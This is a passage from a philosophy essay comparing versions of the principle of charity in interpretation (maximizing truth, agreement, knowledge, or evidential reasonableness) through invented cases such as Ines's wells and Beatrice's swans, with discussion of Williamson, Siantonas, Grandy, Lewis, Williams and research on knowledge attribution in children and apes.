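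The other tie appears if we leave out "that guy" and swap the two men, so that "Jones" refers to Smith and "this guy" refers to Jones. "Jones is raking leaves" now expresses something the speaker knows about Smith, and "This guy was at the market" expresses something he knows about Jones. The correct reading and the swapped one each score 7, whether we count sentences or distinct things known. They tie because the speaker is confused and accepts each claim in both forms.

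Williamson's answer to Martin's case of the two sweets suggests breaking the tie by asking what the speaker would know in nearby situations. If Smith walked closer and the speaker saw his mistake, he would stop accepting "Jones is raking leaves" and "This guy was at the market", and the correct reading would win. But if we count distinct things known, this doesn't break the tie created by "that guy". Even after discovering his mistake, the speaker could express everything he knows about Jones by saying "that guy", so what the name refers to would still make no difference to the count.

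### Thirty confused speakers

Williamson held that the meanings of public words depend on the whole community, so Al-Khalfa also tests two ways of scoring a community's knowledge. One pools everyone's sentences and knowledge as if they belonged to a single speaker, which brings back the same problems. The other scores each speaker separately and adds up the results.

Suppose 30 people in a community of 100 mistake Smith for Jones, and each learns 100 facts about Smith in a day. If we count sentences, these facts add 3,000 points to the correct reading, on which "Jones" refers to Jones, and 6,000 to the reading on which it refers to Smith. If all 100 people also know 10 facts about Jones, the correct reading gains 1,000 points but is still 2,000 behind. The other 70 people accept "Jones is not this guy", which adds only 70 more. On this count, one day of mistaken identity by a minority is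 enough to make "Jones" refer to Smith for the whole community.

Adding up the community's knowledge favored the majority in Alfred's case, where everyone had the same number of relevant beliefs, but here the minority has learned far more about the man. The result depends on the numbers, because people who are not confused could accept many other denials, such as "Jones is not standing there". If each of the 70 knew 29 such things, the correct reading would score slightly higher. But Al-Khalfa could restore the problem by letting the confused speakers learn more about Smith. Using the average, median or most common score instead of the total doesn't solve the problem in general either.

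Counting the distinct things people know doesn't help decide between the two readings if everyone has another phrase for Jones. Each person, confused or not, then scores the same on both readings, so the totals are equal too. The tie between the correct reading and the swapped one is easier to break, because it takes only one person who can tell the men apart.

### How "Madagascar" moved

Names sometimes change their reference through mistakes. According to a story that the philosopher Gareth Evans took from an 1898 book on names, "Madagascar" once referred to part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo mistakenly applied it to the island. In Al-Khalfa's fictional version, Polo hears the name from Arab sailors, lands on the island a few days later and assumes it is the place they meant. He settles there, and at eighty he still uses the name and knows a great deal about the island. The name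 seems to refer to the mainland when he arrives, but to the island by the end of his life.

Each way of counting gives the right answer at only one stage of this case, although the case looks promising for knowledge maximization because knowledge about the island increased greatly as the reference changed.

| | Sentences that express knowledge: mainland / island | Distinct things known: mainland / island | Correct reference |
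|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 5 / 6 | 5 / 2 | Mainland |
| At eighty | 8 / 12 | 8 / 5 | Island |

Counting sentences already favors the island when Polo arrives, but counting distinct things known would still favor the mainland however long he lived. He can express each new fact about the island by saying "this island", so each one adds a point to both readings and the mainland stays three ahead.

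Counting sentences gives the right result for the later stage, but it ignores time. Polo might learn as much in a busy first day as another settler would in years, and the name's reference should not change that quickly. Al-Khalfa considers whether the reference changed because Polo and his community came to care more about the island, but doubts that the amount people know can represent how much they care.

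### Whether the failures belong to knowledge

Al-Khalfa's results do not favor true belief over knowledge. The calculation depends only on a list of things the speaker knows and a list of sentences that may express them. If we call the four things the speaker knows about Jones and Smith his true beliefs instead, every number in the table stays the same. The numbers would also stay the same if the list contained the beliefs he shares with an interpreter, so maximizing agreement faces the same difficulty.

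A defender of truth maximization could use Jackman's weights. If the speaker learned that the man with the rake was not the man he had met, he would keep "Jones was at the market" and give up "Jones is raking leaves", along with everything else he had concluded about Jones by watching Smith. The first belief therefore outweighs the others, however many there are. Polo at eighty, by contrast, might give up what the sailors told him before he gave up the belief that he lived in Madagascar. The weights would then explain why the name's reference changed. But these cases depend much more on how people would revise their beliefs than on the number of truths.

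Williamson has a different reply. Al-Khalfa stipulates what the speaker knows and then credits any sentence that expresses it, however the speaker came to accept that sentence. But in the case where Emanuel knew Elsie, Williamson required the judgment itself to be knowledge. The speaker accepts "Jones is this guy" because he failed to recognize a distant figure, and he could easily have made the same mistake about someone else. Even if the sentence meant only that Smith is Smith, his accepting it would not seem to be knowledge. The same is true of "This guy is Jones" and "Jones is raking leaves", which depend on the same mistake. Without these three sentences, the Smith reading falls from 6 to 3 and the correct reading wins with 4. The facts he learns while watching Smith no longer count twice. A defender of truth maximization cannot give this reply, because a sentence can be true however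 someone came to accept it.

The stricter count also gives the right result when Polo arrives, by 5 to 3. It gives the right result when he is eighty only if "Madagascar is this island" counts as something he has come to know, even though he first accepted it by mistake. He would certainly recognize the island by then, but the most natural reason for disregarding his original mistake is that the name now refers to the island, which is what the principle was supposed to explain.

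Al-Khalfa argues that the problem remains even if an interpreter has to work out knowledge and meaning together. Two complete interpretations could attribute the same knowledge to the speaker and differ only over the name "Jones", so the amount of knowledge could not explain why one was better. One reply is to use the stricter count, since the interpretations would still differ over which of his sentences the speaker accepts through knowledge. This reply would need an account of when a mistaken identification prevents someone from knowing, a question Al-Khalfa sets aside in the examples.

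A defender could instead treat charity as one constraint among several, as every version must. In Båve's example, an interpreter who cared only about truth could take every sentence to mean that 1 = 1. Similarly, one who cared only about knowledge could assign each sentence a different piece of mathematics that the speaker knows. Al-Khalfa, who raises this second problem, allows that knowledge maximization might still have a place in a more complex theory. Another constraint could be that a name keeps the reference it had when the speaker learned it, unless there is a good reason for it to change. That would settle the case of Jones, because the butcher introduced himself by name, but knowledge would then have little to do with the result.

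## How each version treats a subject who lacks the interpreter's evidence

The man who mistook Smith for Jones was confused about whom he was looking at, but a subject can be clear about what she is looking at and still know much less about it than the interpreter does. An invented example with a short list of sentences shows what each version of charity implies about such a subject. The sentences are about six different objects, so it doesn't matter whether we count sentences or distinct things known.

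### Six wells

Ines looks into six wells in a village and sincerely says of each, "That's dral". Four are clear, and she sees them in good light. The other two are cloudy, but she reaches them at dusk and doesn't notice. All six happen to be low in arsenic, a poison that only a laboratory could detect. Ines has never heard of arsenic, and some of the clear wells in the next village are high in it. The interpreter already understands everything else Ines says and has to decide whether "dral" means "clear" or "low in arsenic".

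Every interpreter in this example has inspected the wells by daylight and knows which are clear. Some also have an accurate laboratory report on arsenic in the wells, while the others have no opinion about it.

| | If "dral" means "clear" | If "dral" means "low in arsenic" |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth score** | 4 | 6 |
| **Agreement score, with the report** | 4 | 6 |
| **Agreement score, without the report** | 4 | 0 |
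| **Knowledge score** | 4 | 0 |

"Clear" is surely the right reading, since Ines can see whether water is clear but cannot detect arsenic. Maximizing truth selects the other reading, because it makes all six of her statements true, though only by luck, while "clear" makes four true and two mistaken. Maximizing knowledge selects "clear", because on that reading Ines knows that the four wells are clear. Her mistakes at dusk don't undermine this knowledge, since she made them in much worse conditions. On the other reading she would know nothing about any of the wells, since she would have said the same thing about clear wells in the next village.

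Under agreement maximization, the best reading depends on the interpreter's evidence. Suppose an interpreter who has not seen the report reads "dral" as "clear". When the report arrives, "low in arsenic" becomes the better reading by this standard, although nothing about Ines has changed. The visitor who climbed the west hill also changed her reading when she learned more, but she moved to the right reading, whereas this interpreter gives it up after learning something true.

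Her mistake could be dangerous. If she thinks Ines can tell which wells are low in arsenic, and Ines calls a well in the next village "dral", she may trust Ines and drink from it.

### A mistaken report

The agreement and truth versions gave the same scores for the interpreter who had the report because the report was accurate. Suppose instead that the laboratory mixed up its samples. The report lists five of the six wells as low in arsenic and one as high, but only two are actually low.

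| | If "dral" means "clear" | If "dral" means "low in arsenic" |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth score** | 4 | 2 |
| **Agreement score, with the mistaken report** | 4 | 5 |
| **Knowledge score** | 4 | 0 |

An interpreter who believes the report and maximizes agreement will still choose "low in arsenic", and so credit Ines with several false beliefs that come from the laboratory's mix-up, which Ines has never heard about. Maximizing truth now favors "clear". On the arsenic reading, the agreement score exceeds the truth score by three, which is *m* − *u* in the earlier formula. If the two wells that are really low are among the five on the list, *m* is 3 and *u* is 0.

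Truth maximization gives the right answer here only because so few of the wells are low in arsenic. If four were low, the two readings would tie at four, and if five were low, truth maximization would select "low in arsenic." So under truth maximization, what Ines means depends on the arsenic, though not on the interpreter's file. A change in the groundwater that nobody in the village could detect might change the meaning of her word.

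### What Ines would say

A defender of truth maximization can reply that six sentences are too few. If Ines walked to the next village and looked into a clear well full of arsenic, she would call that "dral" too. She would be right if the word means "clear" and wrong if it means "low in arsenic". If we count what she would say as well as what she has said, each such well adds one point to the first reading and none to the second. Three such wells would change the original score from 4–6 to 7–6. Cloudy wells with little arsenic have the same effect if she sees them in daylight, because she would deny that they were "dral".

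This is a good reply, and it also works for the version that maximizes agreement. An interpreter with accurate reports on all the wells would now choose "clear", just as she did before she had any report. The idea is close to Davidson's "just when" rule, which also covers cases where the speaker doesn't say yes.

But the reply concedes a good deal, because it changes what truth maximization measures. The principle originally measured how many of a subject's beliefs are true. Now beliefs that Ines doesn't have, about wells she may never visit, help determine the content of the beliefs she does have.

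The result also depends on which situations we count. At dusk Ines would call almost any well "dral", so if we included hundreds of evening visits to cloudy wells with little arsenic, "low in arsenic" would win again. It seems right to concentrate on visits in good light, and the obvious reason is that she can then see whether the water is clear. But that is a fact about her evidence, which truth maximization was supposed to do without.

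The revised count also comes close to Williamson's standard. When we count what Ines would say about the next clear well, we are in effect checking whether she could easily have been wrong on each reading, which is the test of a safe belief. The arsenic reading scores lower because it makes her right by luck. The two standards still differ, since Williamson holds that knowledge requires more than safety, but a truth maximizer who gives this reply has accepted his main complaint about lucky true belief.

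### When the evidence misleads

Knowledge maximization favors the correct reading when the options are "clear" and "low in arsenic", but an interpreter has more than two readings to consider. Suppose "dral" means "looks clear to me now". All six wells looked clear to Ines, and she knew that they did, so on this reading she has six pieces of knowledge, compared with four if the word means "clear". Her two mistakes disappear because her remarks are now about how the water looked to her rather than the water itself.

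Siantonas describes a similar case. Rogier is traveling in a country with distinctive barns, and he coins the word "barnia" for them. On his first day he sees sixteen apparent barns, all of them facades with nothing behind them. If "barnia" covers facades as well as barns, Rogier knows that he saw sixteen barnias, where they were and what they looked like. If it covers only real barns, he is wrong about all sixteen, although he is right that all barnias are barns. Maximizing knowledge favors including the facades. Yet when Rogier examines a facade, he says that it is not a barnia, without stopping to reconsider what the word means.

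Misleading evidence causes a further problem when people act on it. Suppose Ines comes to a seventh well, with a notice on it that reads "Safe to drink". Someone forged the notice without testing the water, which happens to be safe. Ines reads the notice, says "This well is brell" and drinks. "Brell" might mean "safe" or "displays a safety notice". If it means "displays a safety notice", she knows that the well is brell, because she can see the notice. If it means "safe", she is right only by luck. Maximizing knowledge therefore favors the notice reading, while maximizing truth favors neither, because she is right on both. If the water were poisoned, maximizing truth would also favor the notice reading, and so would maximizing agreement with anyone who had tested the water.

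Yet only the belief that the well is safe explains why Ines drank. She was thirsty and didn't want to fall ill, so believing that the water was safe gave her a reason to drink it. Believing that the well has a notice would give her no such reason unless she also believed that wells with notices are safe. The interpreter would then need to find another sentence or belief of hers about safety, and would face the same choice in interpreting it.

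An interpreter could keep the notice reading by giving Ines a strange desire, such as a wish to drink wherever there is a notice. Her behavior alone can't rule this out. Siantonas, explaining Williamson's argument, imagines someone who walks north to an oasis because he thinks a crew is filming a television debate there and he wants to join the audience. He also believes that people show they are ready to ask a question by taking a drink, so he drinks and survives. Odd beliefs and odd desires can together produce the same behavior as sensible ones, so a principle that scores only beliefs cannot exclude the odd desires on its own.

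Her other sentences may settle the meaning of "brell". Suppose she also calls her own well and her sister's well "brell". Officials have tested both and told her that they are safe, but neither has a notice. She then has two pieces of knowledge if "brell" means "safe" and one if it means "displays a safety notice", so maximizing knowledge selects the right reading. But if all the other wells she calls "brell" have genuine notices, she knows as much about them on either reading, and the forged notice leads the principle to select the wrong one.

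One remedy would be to ask what Ines had good reason to believe about the seventh well. Siantonas instead proposes one that keeps knowledge as the standard. He motivates it with a case where the subject's evidence is accurate but incomplete.

### Beatrice and the black swans

Beatrice is a European living at the time when Europeans are first documenting the animals of Australia. As a young woman she accepts "All swans are white". Siantonas assumes for simplicity that all European swans are white. If her word "swan" covers only European swans, she has seen enough of them to know that the sentence is true. If it covers all swans, she is wrong, because there are black swans in Australia. On either meaning, she knows that the birds on her local river are swans. Maximizing knowledge therefore favors the narrower meaning.

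Later in life Beatrice hears reports from Australia, readily starts to deny that all swans are white, and comes to accept "There are swans in Australia". These new beliefs are knowledge only if "swan" covers Australian birds too, so maximizing knowledge now favors the wider meaning. This implies that Beatrice never changed her mind about swans. Her word changed its meaning, and she was right both times. Siantonas thinks this description is wrong, and he is surely right. She made a reasonable generalization, learned that it was false and gave it up, and she might even say so herself.

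Maximizing truth gives the same result as maximizing knowledge. So does maximizing agreement, if the interpreter knows about black swans. An interpreter who had never heard of them would agree with the young Beatrice on either reading. A well-informed interpreter who maximizes agreement credits Ines with beliefs about arsenic that she could not have had, and overlooks a mistake that Beatrice really made. Maximizing knowledge avoids the first error but not the second, because the interpreter can credit a person with knowledge by reading her words more narrowly, so that the beliefs they express count as knowledge.

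A defender might count everything Beatrice knows over her whole life. What she later learns about Australian swans would then favor the wider meaning, and could easily outweigh one early generalization. Siantonas answers by imagining another Beatrice, who dies of a sudden illness before the reports arrive. The narrower meaning gives this Beatrice the most knowledge over her whole life. But until the illness, the two Beatrices are exactly alike, and they use the word in the same way in response to the same birds. It is hard to believe that they mean different things by it just because one of them will later hear the reports.

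### Dispositions to know

Both women would give up "All swans are white" if they heard about black swans, although only one of them has the chance. Siantonas concludes that interpretation should consider such dispositions even when nothing ever triggers them. On his theory, the correct interpretation is the one on which the subject is best disposed to know. He also describes this as maximizing the subject's knowledge across normal cases. Like the truth maximizer who counts what Ines would say, Siantonas looks beyond a person's actual beliefs, but he asks which of the further beliefs would be knowledge.

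Siantonas compares two interpretations of someone whose phone shows 9:30 when it is really 10:30. On the first, the person believes it is 9:30, and on the second, 10:30. Maximizing truth favors the second, and so does maximizing agreement with an interpreter who has a working watch. The two interpretations tie on knowledge, since the person doesn't know the time on either. But someone who believes what a phone shows will normally know the time, while someone who adds an hour normally won't. Siantonas therefore interprets the person as believing it is 9:30, which is plainly the correct interpretation.

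In Beatrice's case, he weighs the dispositions she would have on each reading of "swan". If the word means only European swans, she generalizes carefully from many examples, which is a good way to acquire knowledge. But she is also disposed to conclude from reports about birds in Australia that some European swans are black, which is a very bad way. If the word means swans in general, her early generalization is riskier, but she responds to the Australian reports exactly as she should. She is therefore better disposed to acquire knowledge if the word has the wider meaning.

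The same approach helps with Ines, because the readings that make her first statements true would make her later corrections false. If someone showed her that the notice was a forgery, she would stop calling the well "brell" even though the notice was still in front of her. On the notice reading, she would be denying something she could plainly see. Likewise, if she went back to the two cloudy wells in the morning, she would say that they had not been "dral" after all. If "dral" meant "looks clear", this would be false, since they had looked clear to her the evening before.

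This theory depends on a distinction between normal and abnormal cases, and Siantonas acknowledges that some philosophers find the idea of normality too loose for serious work. He answers that normality depends on what needs special explanation, not on frequency. A family may normally gather at Christmas even if illness or snow has prevented it in most years, because only a missed gathering needs special explanation. He treats lies as abnormal for a similar reason, since they succeed only because people generally make assertions to share what they know, and the forged notice is abnormal in the same way.

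The implication for Beatrice is less clear. News of black swans supports the wider meaning only if hearing it is among her normal cases, and for most of European history nobody could have heard any. A longer list of dispositions could also be as hard to add up as a list of beliefs. Still, Siantonas's theory gives better results than the simple principle for the phone, the swans and the notice, in each case by allowing the subject to be wrong.

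### When the subject knows more

The interpreter may also lack evidence that the subject has. An interpreter can be sure that someone knows whether a well is low in arsenic without having any idea whether it is. An all-knowing interpreter would never face this problem, so it matters only for charity as a method, but real interpreters face it constantly.

Suppose Tomas, the village clerk, has read an accurate report on the six wells. The interpreter knows this but hasn't read the report herself. Tomas calls four of the wells "tol" and the other two "vek". These words might mean "low in arsenic" and "high in arsenic", or "north of the road" and "south of the road". The interpreter can see where the wells are, and on the second reading four of his six remarks would be true.

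If she maximizes agreement, she will choose the reading about the road, by 4 to 0, because she has no opinion about the arsenic in any of the wells. If she maximizes knowledge, she can reason, without learning any of the results herself, that Tomas has read the report and so would know all six things if he were talking about arsenic, but at most four if he were talking about the road.

This tells her what he is talking about, but not which word means "low". She needs some other clue, such as seeing that Tomas drinks only from the "tol" wells. She can then take "tol" to mean "low in arsenic", and by trusting him she learns that those four wells are low. She now agrees with everything he said about the wells. But this agreement results from interpreting him correctly, so she could not have used it to choose the interpretation.

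An interpreter who wants to maximize truth can do almost as well by judging that a man who has read the report is probably right about all six wells. To judge this, she has to consider what Tomas has read, although the truth score depends only on whether his beliefs are true.

### How people attribute knowledge

*Knowledge before Belief*, a 2021 review by Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues of research on apes, children and adults, argues that attributing knowledge is a more basic ability than attributing belief. One mark of this ability, on this account, is that we can represent others as knowing things we don't know ourselves. You can say that Suzy knows where to buy an Italian newspaper without knowing where to buy one yourself. We don't use "believes" in the same way, since nobody says that Suzy "believes where" to buy a newspaper.

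Apes seem able to do something similar. In an experiment by Krachun and colleagues that the review describes, a human competitor could see which of two containers held food, while the chimpanzees and bonobos could not. The experimenters then switched the containers while both the competitor and the ape watched. When the competitor reached for one, the apes tended to choose it too, as if they took the competitor to know where the food was. They ignored the reach when they had seen for themselves that the food was in the other container, so they weren't just copying. But if the switch happened while the competitor was not watching, the competitor would reach for the wrong container, and the apes should have chosen the other one. They failed to do this, although five-year-old children succeeded.

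Human development appears to follow the same order. Infants search for a hidden object where an adult points, even though they don't know where it is themselves. At age three, children can often say who knows what is in a closed box, but most can't say what someone with a false belief thinks until they are at least four. Adults are quicker to judge what someone knows than what someone thinks, in both English and French.

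Phillips and colleagues suggest that we attribute knowledge mainly to learn from other people. If a ball is in one of two boxes and you don't know which, being told that Anna knows won't help you predict where she will look, but you will know whom to ask. The interpreter learned from Tomas in this way. But to predict what people will do, it is usually enough to know what they believe, however they came to believe it. An interpreter who could attribute only knowledge could not predict that Ines would drink from a poisoned well with a forged notice.

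The contrast between learning and prediction is not sharp. The review also describes a study by Turri, one of its authors, in which people's predictions of what someone would do followed what they thought the person knew more closely than what they thought the person believed. *The distinctive character of knowledge* (Nagel 2020) points out that knowledge entails true belief, so it can be hard to explain why we naturally see an action as driven by knowledge and not by true belief, or the reverse. If the notice had been genuine, we could have explained Ines's drinking by what she knew or by what she believed.

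Rakoczy and Proft (2022), in *Knowledge before belief ascription*, accept that some way of tracking what others know comes before attributing beliefs to them, but they doubt that it amounts to attributing knowledge in the full sense. Suppose Eve sees Clark Kent enter a house. Whether she knows that Superman is in the house depends on whether she knows that Clark Kent is Superman. Children don't appreciate this until about four, the age at which they begin to understand false beliefs. According to Rakoczy and Proft, the early ability tracks only what someone has witnessed, not how that person thinks of it.

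This objection matters for interpreting Ines, who has seen six wells that are low in arsenic, just as Eve has seen Superman. An interpreter who keeps track only of which wells Ines has seen has no reason to prefer "clear" to "low in arsenic". The interpreter needs the full concept of knowledge to apply knowledge maximization to her, and if Rakoczy and Proft are right, people acquire that concept along with the concept of belief.

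The order of development is also in dispute. Sobel (2021), in *There's more to consider than knowledge and belief*, notes many cases where children seem to grasp belief before knowledge. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested in many laboratories whether people look ahead differently depending on whether an agent knows something. The 703 adults did, but the 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, though the task may have been too demanding to reveal an ability they had.

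An interpreter also has to recognize ignorance to avoid reading her own information into Ines's words. In an experiment reported in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025), three bonobos watched someone hide food under one of three cups. Their human partner, who would find the food and let them have it, sat behind a barrier that was either solid or had a window. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often and sooner when the partner couldn't see where the food was hidden. Townrow and Krupenye took this as evidence that the bonobos could represent the partner's ignorance.

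Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, disagree. (Santos also co-wrote *Knowledge before Belief*.) They describe a prisoner chained up in a dungeon with the key just outside the window. If a stranger walked past, the prisoner would bang on the glass and point to the key without having any idea what the stranger knew. The bonobos may likewise have pointed because they had no view about what their partner knew. To show that bonobos attribute ignorance, an experimenter would have to show that they expect an ignorant person to behave in particular ways. For example, they might expect the person to look for information, or be surprised if the person found food on the first try in one of fifty hiding places. Tauzin, in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, points to considerably larger samples and suggests that only humans may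 adapt their communication to what others know.

Royka and Santos's distinction also applies to human interpreters. Someone who has never considered what Ines knows about the arsenic may well interpret her words as if she knew the laboratory results. Someone who thinks she is unaware of the arsenic will expect her to drink willingly from a well whose water is clear but contaminated.

### The versions compared

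The table counts only sentences the subjects actually accept. The agreement entries for the notice and the swans apply when the interpreter knows the relevant facts. The entry for the notice also requires that no other sentence favor either reading.

| Gap in evidence | Right reading | Agreement | Truth | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines cannot detect arsenic; the report is accurate | Clear | Low in arsenic with the report, clear without it | Low in arsenic | Clear |
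| Ines cannot detect arsenic; the report is mistaken | Clear | Low in arsenic | Clear | Clear |
| Ines trusts a forged notice; the water happens to be safe | Safe | Tie | Tie | Displays a notice |
| Ines trusts a forged notice; the water is poisoned | Safe | Displays a notice | Displays a notice | Displays a notice |
| Beatrice has not heard of black swans | All swans | European swans | European swans | European swans |
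| Tomas has read a report that the interpreter has not | Level of arsenic | Side of the road | Level of arsenic | Level of arsenic |

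## Interpreting people by what their evidence supports

Ines had good reason to think the seventh well was safe, and Beatrice had good reason to think all swans were white. Maximizing truth, knowledge or agreement with a well-informed interpreter gives no credit for a false belief, however good the subject's reasons. Several philosophers have instead proposed judging an interpretation by how well the beliefs it attributes fit the subject's evidence, which allows for reasonable mistakes.

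### The man with a martini

Richard Grandy introduced the principle of humanity in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973). As Siantonas explains it, Grandy thought that we translate people's words mainly to predict their actions, which we do by inferring their beliefs and desires from the translation. We can't observe other people's beliefs and desires, but we know how our own fit together, so we can use ourselves as a model.

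Siantonas illustrates the idea with a bridegroom. Suppose one translation implies that he wants to dance with his bride but thinks he will look clumsy. We can predict that he will dance anyway, because most of us would. Suppose another translation implies that he wants to dance with an abacus and believes that this will halve the number of shots Leeds United take at goal. We could not predict what he would do next, so Grandy would reject that translation as useless.

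Grandy's main example is about a man called Paul, who arrives at a party, looks at someone drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." That man is not a philosopher, but a man out of sight in the garden is, and he is also drinking a martini. If Paul's phrase refers to the man in the garden, the remark is true. Maximizing truth therefore favors that interpretation, as does maximizing agreement with a guest who has met both men. Grandy thought that Paul was surely talking about the man in front of him. In Paul's place, we would have no opinion about someone we had never seen, but we might easily mistake a stranger for a philosopher.

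Knowledge maximization handles Paul's case less well than Emanuel's, because Emanuel could see what Celia was wearing. Paul's remark is false of one man and true of the other only by luck, so it expresses no knowledge on either reading. The two readings therefore tie unless Paul also says something he can see to be true, such as "The man with a martini is standing by the window". The principle of humanity can break the tie without a second remark, because it ranks interpretations by how closely the subject's beliefs and desires match those we would have in the same position.

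If we had looked into the six wells as Ines did, knowing nothing about arsenic, we would have formed no beliefs about it. If we had read the forged notice, we would have believed the water was safe. Davidson could accept the second result, since he allowed for errors an interpreter can explain. Grandy's principle also rules out attributing true beliefs that we would not have reached in the subject's place, which Davidson's stated rules did not clearly do.

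### Likeness in reasoning

The principle of humanity may seem to reintroduce agreement as similarity in how people reason. Suppose two interpreters watch Ines read the notice. One trusts such notices, but the other distrusts them all and would have formed no opinion about the water. If each asks what she would have believed in Ines's place, only the first will conclude that Ines thinks the well is safe.

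A defender of agreement could avoid a similar problem by choosing an interpreter who makes no mistakes. In the blog post *Maximizing similarity and charity*, Robert Williams applied the same idea to similarity. If the ideal interpreter is an "omniscient saint", then making Ines as similar to the interpreter as possible means crediting her with as much knowledge and virtue as possible. Williams at first welcomed this result but then saw a problem. Ordinary people can interpret each other by assuming similarity because they share flaws as well as strengths, so each of them, unlike an omniscient saint, is a fair sample of human psychology. The ideal interpreter should therefore compare Ines with a representative human being, but then what she believes seems to depend on whom we choose as the representative, which Williams called "disappointingly relativistic".

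This dependence on the interpreter does much less harm than dependence on her opinions. Reading the laboratory report changes what an interpreter believes about the wells, but it doesn't change how she would have responded to clear water if she had never seen the report. She can therefore learn any number of facts without assuming that Ines believes them. If the distrustful interpreter is distrustful because she was cheated in the past, she can correct herself too, since that experience is part of her own history and she should leave it out when she imagines being in Ines's position. The principle still goes wrong if two people would reason differently from the same history, because the interpreter then attributes her own habits of reasoning to the subject.

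### Karl's evidence and Karl's actions

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave likeness in reasoning a more exact form. His interpreter knows all the physical facts about a man named Karl, including what light and sound have reached him and how his body has moved. Lewis proposed six constraints on what Karl believes, desires and means:

- **Charity:** Karl believes and desires what he ought to.
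- **Rationalization:** His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- **Truthfulness:** He and the people he talks to share a convention of trying to say only what is true in their language.
- **Generativity:** The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and preferably simple set of rules.
- **Manifestation:** What he is disposed to say normally shows what he believes.
- **Triangle:** His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

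A crude version of charity would make Karl's beliefs the same as ours, as far as the other constraints allow. Lewis thought it more charitable to consider Karl's circumstances. We should not ascribe to him beliefs of ours that "he has been given no reason to share", and we should ascribe to him the errors that we would have made with his evidence and training. Lewis therefore suggested that there must be a single inductive method, a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, that fits both Karl and us. If we call the method *M*:

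*M*(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs

*M*(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

The match is only approximate because training can affect how people reason. Karl, for example, may never have learned to avoid hasty generalizations. Lewis admitted that what Karl ought to believe is only our opinion, but asked, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" That is a good answer for someone trying to interpret Karl, but it is less satisfying as an account of what makes Karl's beliefs what they are, since people with different opinions about good reasoning would give different accounts.

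The rationalization constraint uses decision theory, on which a rational person chooses the action with the highest expected value. Suppose Ines values drinking safe water at 10, drinking poisoned water at −100 and staying thirsty at 0. If her confidence that the water is safe is *p*, the expected value of drinking is:

10*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 110*p* − 100

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than about 0.91. Ines drinks, which makes sense if we interpret her as almost sure that the water is safe, but not if we interpret her as believing only that the well has a notice and being unsure about the water.

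Her behavior alone doesn't settle this. If she valued drinking poisoned water at −5, she would only need to be slightly more than one-third confident. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises a general form of this worry, that on one understanding of Lewis's principles of charity and rationalization, anything Karl did would trivially confirm them. That would be true if the interpreter could choose any beliefs and desires that fit his behavior. But charity requires beliefs that fit his evidence and desires that he ought to have, and Ines ought to care a great deal about not being poisoned. The strength of this reply depends on our account of what people ought to believe and want.

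The calculation also gives us only Ines's beliefs. She believes both that the water is safe and that there is a notice, and "This well is brell" could express either belief. Lewis connects beliefs with words through the constraint of truthfulness. "Brell" means "safe" if Ines tries to use it only of safe wells. Her readiness to stop calling the well "brell" when she learns of the forgery suggests that she does.

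Beatrice's early evidence doesn't settle what she means by "swan" either. After seeing many white swans and no others, she could reasonably believe both that European swans are white and that all swans are. The Australian reports distinguish the two beliefs, since they give her a reason to give up only the second. But one of the two Beatrices dies before she hears them. A change Lewis (1983) made in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* helps with her case. He now looked for the scheme of interpretation that works best over everyone of Karl's kind, including people as they might have been. Lewis compared Karl to a defective pocket calculator. An internal state that stores a certain number in other calculators of the same model stores it in the defective one too, even if the state doesn't have its usual effects there. Similarly, the Beatrice who dies young can mean the same by "swan" as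 the one who hears the reports, because she too might have heard them.

### The most reasonable interpretation

Williams built on Lewis's account in his 2020 book *The Metaphysics of Representation*. Pautz's review, *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, summarizes the basic theory as the claim that the correct assignment of beliefs and desires is the one that makes most sense of a person's dispositions to act, given her perceptual evidence. An interpretation scores well if the person's evidence supports her beliefs and her beliefs and desires give her good reasons to act as she does. Ines's evidence gives her no reason to believe anything about arsenic. The notice gives her a reason to believe the water is safe, and this belief gives her a reason to drink.

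In Imperfect Cognitions' *the nature of representation interview* (2015), Williams described a long fascination with arguments that "wild and crazy" interpretations could meet such requirements as well as sensible ones. Siantonas retells the book's example of Lucy, who has viewed a house in York and is now in Leeds, signing a legal document to buy it. On the ordinary interpretation, she believes the house exists and wants to own it. On a paranoid interpretation, she believes nothing exists beyond what she can currently perceive or affect, and she signs because she thinks this will get her a pleasant bedroom to sleep in on Tuesday. On this paranoid interpretation, her beliefs are consistent and her action serves her desires.

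Williams concludes that consistency and effective action are not enough, and that some beliefs are unreasonable in themselves. His argument also requires that it be unreasonable for Lucy to suspend judgment about whether the house still exists. Otherwise, an interpreter could take her to have no opinion. Similarly, an interpreter could protect Ines from error by attributing only cautious beliefs to her, such as that the well has a notice. But if failing to draw a well-supported conclusion is also unreasonable, interpreting her this way doesn't automatically make her more reasonable.

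In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) discusses a false belief that is reasonable in the same way as Beatrice's. In an example from Imogen Dickie, Sally sees a series of red balls turn upward and concludes that all red balls do. But a demon with a tennis racquet is changing their direction on a whim. Williams holds that Sally's belief is justified because she reasoned well from biased data.

The theory still needs a standard of reasonableness, and Williams is attracted to Alvin Plantinga's, which counts a belief as justified if it comes from a properly functioning part of the mind that aims at true beliefs and reliably produces them in normal circumstances. Siantonas shows why the theory needs something like this with three cases in which reasonableness seems to favor the wrong interpretation.

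Sarah remembers an old acquaintance and thinks, "He had red hair." She is thinking of Robbie, the only person she has known who fits the memory. But her belief might seem just as reasonable if "he" referred to Bob, a stranger in a café across the road, because it is generally reasonable for her to trust her memory. Knowledge maximization favors Robbie because Sarah has never seen Bob and can't know what color his hair is. Siantonas replies on Williams's behalf that a memory of red hair normally comes from having seen it. If Sarah's memory were about Bob, it would be a malfunction, and her belief would be less reasonable.

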